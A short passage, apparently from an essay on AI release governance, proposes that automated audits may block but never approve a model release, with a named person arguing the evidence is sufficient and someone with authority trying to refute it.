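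A safer arrangement would let automated audits block a release but not approve one. If a model repeated a known failure, the release would stop until someone had read the transcript and decided what to do. A false alarm would cause some delay. If the model passed, a named person would still have to argue that the evidence was sufficient for the planned use, and someone with the authority to delay the release would have to try to refute that argument.
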